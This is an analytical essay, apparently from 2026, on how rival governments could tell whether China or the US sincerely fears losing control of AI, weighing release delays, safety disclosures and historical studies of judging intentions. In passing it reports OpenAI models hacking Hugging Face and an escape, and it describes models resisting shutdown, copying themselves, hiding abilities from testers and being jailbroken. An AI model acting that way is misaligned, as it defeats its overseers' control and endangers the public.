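SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It could match published safety test results to only 31 of them (3.6%). For nine models (1.1%), the results were available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure for 813. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports these figures, citing Reuters.

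These figures cover only published tests. Companies may have run others privately, and regulators may have seen security assessments that the public has not. The 857 models also date back to 2021, when no language model could have escaped anyone's control. Counting only each company's most capable model since 2025 would better show how the state treats dangerous systems.

The count does show that the state has tolerated companies publishing almost no test results. Requiring publication would take the government little effort and would let outside researchers look for mistakes. A government that feared losing control of AI might still prefer secrecy if the results would help hackers or show Washington how advanced a model was. But a government only pretending to be afraid would have good reason to require publication, because alarming test results would make its fear more convincing. The lack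 of publication is therefore somewhat unexpected under both hypotheses, and its likelihood ratio is probably not far from 1.

The simplest explanation is that Chinese officials did not treat published safety results as a priority. That may change, because version 3.0 of TC260's safety framework, which discusses models that resist shutdown, came out only in the month the count ended. If Beijing required safety results for new frontier models and held back the models that failed, analysts would have much better evidence than the framework alone provides.

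### Delays with other causes

Foreign restrictions cause some delays. American chip rules appear to have delayed GLM-5.5, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. If so, the delay is not evidence of what Beijing fears. Beijing could still present such a delay as caution by announcing a safety review of a model that was not ready, and it would give up almost nothing by doing so. An analyst should find out whether the model was finished when the review began, perhaps from employees or from customers who had already tried it.

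Companies also delay their own work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI presented the pause as its own decision, so it is mainly evidence about OpenAI. If the US government had ordered it, the pause would be stronger evidence of official fear than either of the June holds, because it stopped some training and followed an escape.

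It can be hard to tell whether a company chose a delay or the government imposed it, because a company may act voluntarily to avoid an order. Complaints from the company help readers tell the two apart, as they did with GPT-5.6, but only where companies dare to complain. A Chinese company that disagreed with its regulators would probably keep quiet, and the case of Ant Group helps to explain why.

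Ant, a financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. It expected to raise about $34 billion, more than any previous share sale. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the listing the next day. The regulators also had a financial reason to intervene, because Ant arranged a very large volume of loans while putting little of its own money at risk.

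The sum was about 60 times the cost of the 30-day hold in the example, though Ant lost a fundraising opportunity rather than revenue. Fear of losing control of AI played no part in the decision, so even a very expensive delay can have nothing to do with that fear. Beijing has also shown that it can stop a national champion within days, so it would have less excuse if it never delayed a dangerous AI model.

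### Tests of specificity

The best clue to the purpose of a delay is what officials learned just before they imposed it. If a model had resisted shutdown, copied itself or hidden its abilities from testers, the delay would fit a fear of losing control. It would fit better if the government allowed the model's release only after the developer had corrected that behaviour. Published accounts link neither of the June holds to such a finding. A government could also arrange a frightening test result to justify a delay it wanted for other reasons, so an analyst should check whether independent testers could reproduce the result.

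A second check is whether the delay covers the state's own military systems. A government that keeps a model from the public because people may be unable to stop it has at least as much reason to keep it away from weapons. Neither the American nor the Chinese rules pass this test. The American review window applies to models that companies plan to release. The Center for AI Safety also mentions reports that the Pentagon had revised its targeting principles in a way that could let AI make critical decisions. China's registration rules cover services for the public, so they do not apply to the armed forces.

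Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a frightened government might still exempt its armed forces if it expects its rival to do the same or trusts military engineers to keep a model isolated. Stopping a military project would be far more persuasive, since the government would give up an advantage it values highly, though rivals would struggle to see that it had done so.

Lobbying tests how committed a government is to a delay. Under industry pressure, the administration cut its 90-day window to 30 days but kept the review. The hold on GPT-5.6 was hardly tested, because OpenAI got roughly the timing it wanted. Axios reported that Altman had told employees in June he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later". In China, where companies lobby mostly in private, an analyst may have to infer the pressure from its results, such as an exemption for one national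 champion or a review that ends unusually early.

Who lobbied for the delay also matters. Holding back one company's model helps its competitors, so a hold may last because they want it to. If a government held back all its leading companies at once, none would gain an advantage at home, and each would have reason to lobby against the hold. The government would lose far more goodwill by keeping that hold in place for several months than it lost over the two holds in June.

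## How observers select and misread the evidence

A delay to a national champion's model can change a rival's policy only if the rival's officials notice it and take it as evidence that the other government fears losing control of AI. Historical research suggests they may do neither. Leaders and their intelligence agencies tend to look at different evidence, and officials who already distrust a government can explain away even a large sacrifice.

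### Three theories of how officials judge a rival

In 2013 the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, then at Princeton University, published *In the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how officials judge an adversary's long-term intentions. She drew on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to test three theories:

- **The behaviour thesis:** observers look at costly actions other than arming, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty.
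- **The capabilities thesis:** observers look at the size of the adversary's armed forces and how fast they are growing.
- **The selective attention thesis**, which is her own: leaders trust vivid information and whatever fits their existing beliefs, while intelligence agencies trust the kind of evidence they are best at collecting.

In three historical cases, she checked whether officials changed their minds when a theory predicted they would, and whether they cited the evidence it predicted they would use. She did not ask whether the officials were right, because that would have required knowing what Hitler or the Soviet leaders intended.

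| Case | Who changed their mind | Who did not | What intelligence analysts relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter administration and the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, over Soviet involvement in Africa; President Jimmy Carter, after the invasion of Afghanistan | Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state | Soviet military strength |
| Reagan's second term and the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | President Ronald Reagan and George Shultz, the secretary of state | Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary | Soviet military strength |
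| Britain and Nazi Germany, 1934–39 | Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, from September 1938; Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, in March 1939 | Robert Vansittart, a senior diplomat who had warned of German expansion since 1934 | The pace of German rearmament |

Yarhi-Milo found strong support for selective attention in all three cases. The behaviour thesis explained leaders' judgements moderately well, since leaders responded to some costly actions but seldom agreed on which ones mattered. The capabilities thesis explained the agencies' judgements well but the leaders' poorly. Her British evidence on agencies is thinner, because the Foreign Office handled political intelligence and the military chiefs rarely discussed what Germany wanted.

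Her own theory has an advantage in this comparison because almost any leader's reaction fits some belief the leader already held. She concedes that it cannot predict when someone will change their mind, only who is more likely to. Its prediction that leaders and agencies would differ is more specific, and the evidence supported it.

### Why leaders trusted meetings and agencies counted weapons

After first meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. Carter likewise believed he had reached an understanding with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at their June 1979 summit. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Carter felt personally deceived, and Yarhi-Milo thinks this is partly why the invasion changed his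 view so much. Vance saw the same invasion as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive.

Psychologists have found that people remember concrete, emotional, first-hand experiences better than abstract data and give them more weight. Politicians may also have some reason to trust their impressions of other politicians, because they have spent their careers judging them. Their advisers sometimes defer to them for this reason. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, said he always had to remember that Carter had met Brezhnev and he had not.

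Agencies have different habits because they work with different evidence. Missiles and aircraft sit at known bases, so analysts can count them every year and present the results in a table. George Tenet, a later director of the CIA, said intelligence was "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". American analysts also sometimes reasoned in a circle. They used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project the size of future Soviet forces, then used those projections to infer Soviet intentions.

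Observers could easily repeat this pattern with AI. Trump may judge Xi's fear of losing control by how Xi spoke in Shenzhen, while American agencies count China's chips and data centres. A count of chips helps to show how fast a country could race, but is little help in judging whether its leaders would like to stop.

### How Americans read Gorbachev

Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, gave American officials a great deal of evidence of his intentions through actions that involved sacrifices. In 1987 he accepted a treaty on medium-range missiles that required the Soviet Union to give up more than the United States. In February 1988 he announced that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. Later that year he proposed contested elections with secret ballots, term limits and independent courts, and in December he announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe.

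Reagan and Shultz began to change their minds in 1987, and two events in 1988 persuaded them. When the withdrawal from Afghanistan began, they concluded that Moscow had given up its policy of never letting go of a communist state. They then took the proposed political reforms as a sign that Gorbachev wanted to change the Soviet system itself. In May 1988 Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

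Yarhi-Milo shows that Reagan also responded to things that required much less sacrifice from Moscow. He held long private talks with Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him as a friend. He also gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and was impressed when some received exit permits. Moscow gave up very little by granting the permits, but Reagan had asked for them himself.

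Weinberger saw the same events and did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that the missile treaty was just what Reagan had sought for seven years, but that neither it nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". In 2002 he was still pointing out that Gorbachev was a committed communist. He had spent less time with Soviet leaders than Reagan and Shultz, so he lacked the impressions that influenced them.

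The intelligence agencies were nearly as hard to persuade. They treated Gorbachev's arms control proposals as propaganda, or as a way to gain time while he repaired the economy. Using counts that were too high, they judged that Soviet forces were still modernising and that the missile treaty had not reduced Moscow's ability to fight a nuclear war. They did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

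Hawks can dismiss nearly any reassurance by calling it a trick or pointing to a selfish motive. The Soviet Union did have a selfish motive, because its economy was in trouble and even a leader with no peaceful intentions might have wanted to spend less on missiles and a war. But contested elections saved no money and threatened the Communist Party's hold on power, so they were more specific evidence of a change in Soviet aims than the missile cuts were. Analysts who concentrated on weapons gave the elections little weight.

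A hawk who follows Bayes' rule can remain doubtful but can't ignore informative evidence. Suppose Weinberger had put the chance that Gorbachev was sincere at 5%, and thought a sincere leader four times as likely as a deceptive one to do all this. He should then have moved to about 17%. Staying at 5% makes sense only if a deceptive leader would have been just as likely to do it. Weinberger seems to have preferred to judge Gorbachev by whether he had abandoned communism. That was a poor test, because a communist could sincerely want to end the Cold War.

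Reagan's success does not show that personal impressions are reliable, since Chamberlain also relied on them and Hitler fooled him. Reagan could also check his impressions against what Gorbachev did. If Trump leaves a summit convinced that Xi is frightened of AI, or Xi leaves convinced that Trump is not, their advisers should ask what the other government has done that would be hard to explain if that impression were wrong.

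### Rebel leaders and nuclear plants

Officials may also judge a government by its leader's past. In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) studied about 30 countries that had plants able to make material for a nuclear bomb but had not openly tested a bomb. Such plants can also make fuel for power stations, so other governments had to guess what they were for. For every year from 1945 to 2000, Fuhrmann recorded whether each of a country's neighbours and each major power had threatened, displayed or used force against it.

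He then looked at three signals that should have affected other states' suspicions: a public promise to build a bomb, ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and heavy investment in nuclear power. In a simple comparison, all three appeared to matter. Countries that had ratified the treaty, for example, faced about 40% less risk of a dispute. But none of the three had a statistically significant effect across 9,857 observations once he controlled for distance, military power, democracy and past conflicts. Having a leader who had once taken part in a rebellion raised the risk of a dispute by 67%.

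Fuhrmann's explanation is that foreign officials expect former rebels to take risks and break rules, and so assume these leaders want nuclear weapons. That may be a reasonable guess, because other research finds that former rebels are more aggressive in office.

But military disputes measure belief only indirectly. A state can be sure that its neighbour wants a bomb and still decide not to threaten it, or threaten it over something unrelated, such as a fishing ground. The effect of rebel leaders also disappeared when Fuhrmann looked only at established rivals, a group that China and the United States resemble. The three signals had no detectable effect among rivals either, though that sample was much smaller, with 855 observations. If AI works in the same way, a treaty signature alone may do little to convince Washington or Beijing that the other is afraid.

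### What senders pay and what receivers infer

Laboratory experiments can show whether a signal fails because of who sends it or because its recipients ignore it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three controlled experiments in which some participants could pay to make a threat more convincing. Those randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay, as the theory predicts. But the people they threatened were no more likely to back down after a costly threat than after a free one. Free threats already deterred 51% of participants online and 56% in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

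The cost in those experiments was only 2 on a scale of 10. Quek's later survey on the four kinds of cost also tested a cost of 10. The table gives the threat's average credibility, from 0 (very unlikely to be carried out) to 6 (very likely).

| Kind of cost | No cost | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
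| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

In the first three rows, a small cost scored slightly lower than no cost. These differences could be chance, as could the rise from 4.00 to 4.35 for installment costs. But participants may also have scored small costs lower because they thought a country willing to bear only a small cost was half-hearted. A rival may therefore find a government no more credible after a two-week delay or a small reserve of chips.

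Receivers can also give a signal too much credit. Bradley (2024), in *Real-effort and Communication*, tested promises that took different amounts of effort to send. Receivers trusted the more laborious promises more often, although their senders were not significantly more trustworthy. But when Bradley asked receivers directly, they did not say that more laborious promises were more likely to be honest.

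Observers are also biased against reassuring signals. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that mobilising a small part of an army was enough to convince people that a state was hostile, but withdrawing even a large part did not convince them that it was conciliatory. American voters might likewise take one new Chinese data centre as proof that Beijing wants to win the AI race, but doubt that several halted training runs mean it wants to slow down.

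### Competing readings of China

Western readers of Chinese AI policy have chosen very different evidence. Nearly all 13 entries in MIRI's memo are statements, signatures or diplomatic agreements. Some are quite specific. In 2023, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Such statements are reasonable evidence that China is willing to work with other countries on AI, but weaker evidence that it fears losing control.

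The entries are also not all independent, since Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, appears in four of them. The memo cites the founding of CnAISDA, China's AI safety association, without mentioning that the association seemed to have no staff or budget of its own. It also omits that the think tank CAICT gave loss of control a medium-low priority.

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, wants readers to measure such rhetoric against "observable safety failures". In late 2025 it tricked chatbots from DeepSeek and Alibaba into explaining how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. The trick took about five minutes, and OpenAI had blocked it long before. The project also pointed to a self-driving test car that had run over two pedestrians, and to Beijing's support for open-source models that anyone can misuse.

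These failures are real, but most concern misuse, and none involves a model that resists human control. They may also reveal more about companies than about governments. OpenAI fixed its chatbot while the American government barely regulated AI, so the fix was hardly evidence that the government feared losing control of it.

The group's best evidence that Beijing's concern is staged is a sentence in an expert commentary that accompanied a new safety framework from the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to the commentary, the framework would help "gain international trust in safety and compliance" and so make it easier for Chinese AI to expand abroad. Beijing therefore had a commercial reason to appear concerned, though it could also have been truly concerned.

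An earlier China Media Project article, from July 2025, disputes the idea that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging. It examines a Chinese standard that requires developers to test their models with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the standard. This is good evidence that "safety" in such a pledge may mean censorship, but poor evidence that Beijing doesn't fear losing control of AI, because a government that censors chatbots can also have that fear.

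The specialists in DigiChina's forum disagreed about Xi's July 2026 speech. Rebecca Arcesati concentrated on Xi's vocabulary. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group focused on the warning's place in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end or mention it briefly among other topics, so Lu sees its new prominence as a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". But she adds that leaders who want foreign customers have more reason to show that they share foreign worries, and leaves open whether the change is opportunistic. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, focused on the audience, arguing that Beijing was courting developing countries, not Washington. If she is right, American analysts have less reason to suspect that Xi was trying to trick the United States into slowing down, though he might still have exaggerated his fear to please others.

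| Reader | Main evidence | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Statements by officials and scientists | Enforcement, budgets, delays |
| China Media Project | Jailbreaks, a car accident, censorship rules | Tests for loss of control, the same checks on Washington |
| Arcesati | Xi's choice of words | Whether ministries act on them |
| Lu | The place of safety in the speech, China's progress in AI | Orders and spending behind the speech |
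| Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China | Support for open source, expected regulation | Which danger new rules would address |
| Costigan | The audience for the speech | What officials say to one another |

The forum's contributors wrote within days of the speech, so they could not have weighed what followed it. Arcesati did suggest watching whether the speech led to more technical safety research or to tighter regulation of the industry. More research on keeping models under control would be the more specific sign of fear, because Beijing also tightens regulation for political reasons.

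### Writing down likelihoods in advance

An analyst can guard against selective reading by recording, before an event, how likely the event would be if the rival were sincere and how likely if the rival were staging its concern. For example, six American companies are due to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. A Chinese analyst might estimate now that the companies have a 90% chance of meeting the deadline if Washington is sincere and an 85% chance if it is staging. If the analyst is currently 30% confident that Washington is sincere, that confidence should rise only to 31% if the companies meet the deadline, and fall to about 22% if they miss it. An analyst who has written this down will find it harder to call the hiring of auditors a breakthrough in January, or to dismiss a missed deadline as a detail.

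A test set in advance can still be a bad one. In July 1937 Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions towards Britain unless it broke the 1935 Anglo-German naval agreement. The agreement allowed Germany a fleet about a third the size of Britain's, which would take years to build, so even an aggressive Germany had little reason to break it soon. Hitler renounced it in April 1939, after taking Austria and most of Czechoslovakia. If Henderson had asked how likely an aggressor was to keep the agreement for the next year, he might have seen that keeping it proved very little.

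The method also depends on observers estimating honestly. A determined hawk can write down that a state faking its fear would do everything a sincere one would. But colleagues can then see the claim and ask what evidence would change the hawk's mind, a question nobody seems to have settled with Weinberger.

### Judging one's own government by the same list

A Chinese analyst could infer American indifference from a testing centre with $10 million a year and no permanent director, just as an American analyst might infer Chinese indifference from CnAISDA's lack of staff. The China Media Project's standard of observed failures also raises doubts about Washington, which did not publicly order a halt to training after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

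The comparison also helps analysts estimate how often an indicator appears for reasons other than fear of losing control. American officials know more than outsiders about why their government held back GPT-5.6. If the reason was fear of hackers, they have learned that this fear can easily lead a government to hold back a frontier model, and they should consider the same explanation when Beijing holds one back.

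People make excuses for their own side, so an agency could remove the countries' names from descriptions of what each government did before giving them to its analysts. The analysts would have to say what a six-week delay or a transfer of engineers suggested before they knew which country was involved, although some details would reveal it. They should ask the same questions about each government, but the same evidence may justify different probabilities. For example, a company's silence about a delay means less in China, where complaining is dangerous, than in the United States.

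### Looking for independent causes

Gorbachev's conduct shows why an analyst should look for indicators that no single motive other than sincerity can explain. A shortage of money could explain the missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the cuts in Eastern Europe, so a sceptic could treat all three as one piece of evidence. But it could not easily explain the elections, so a sceptic who believed Gorbachev was pretending needed a second explanation for those.

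For AI, an analyst might look for a delayed model, a secret transfer of specialists to containment work and an order telling officials how to shut down a runaway system. A chip shortage could explain the delay but not the other two. This approach is hard to apply because analysts rarely know enough about a secretive government to be sure that two actions had different causes.

### Does a published list tell governments what to stage?

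Publishing a list of indicators could show governments which signs of fear to fake. Reagan took this risk in 1987, when he announced what Gorbachev could do to show that Soviet intentions had changed, including leaving Afghanistan, releasing certain dissidents and allowing more religious freedom. Yarhi-Milo reports that Reagan took Gorbachev's responses as significant reassurance.

Gorbachev could have released a few dissidents just to please Reagan, but he could not have faked withdrawing an army from Afghanistan while American satellites and Afghan fighters were watching. Once the army had left, his reasons for withdrawing it mattered less. Publishing indicators of this kind does little to make them less reliable, because a government faking one has to give up almost as much as a sincere government would. A long halt to every leading company's training runs would be another such indicator,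 provided that outsiders could verify it.

A list can also help a sincere government, which may not realise that its rival has missed its precautions. Even staged precautions can be useful, because engineers who practise shutting down a data centre for show still learn how to do it. But a rival can learn little from such a drill about whether the government would keep an agreement to slow down.

The objection is much stronger for evidence whose value depends on secrecy. If Beijing learns that American analysts prize leaked orders and quiet transfers of staff, it can arrange for them to find some, and Washington can do the same to Beijing. In the earlier worked example, a secret directive had a likelihood ratio of 8 because only 5% of staging states would let a rival obtain one. If publication doubled that to 10%, the ratio would fall to 4, and the analyst's confidence that the rival is sincere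 would fall from 82% to 69%.

Directives written before the list appeared would keep their full value as evidence, if the analyst could date them reliably. For later ones, agencies can publish the general kinds of evidence they look for and keep their detailed checks secret, much as tax authorities publish the law but not how they choose which returns to audit. A forger in Beijing or Washington may know that the other side looks for shutdown orders, but not that its analysts will compare an order with the data centre's electricity use and the travel records of the engineers named in the order.
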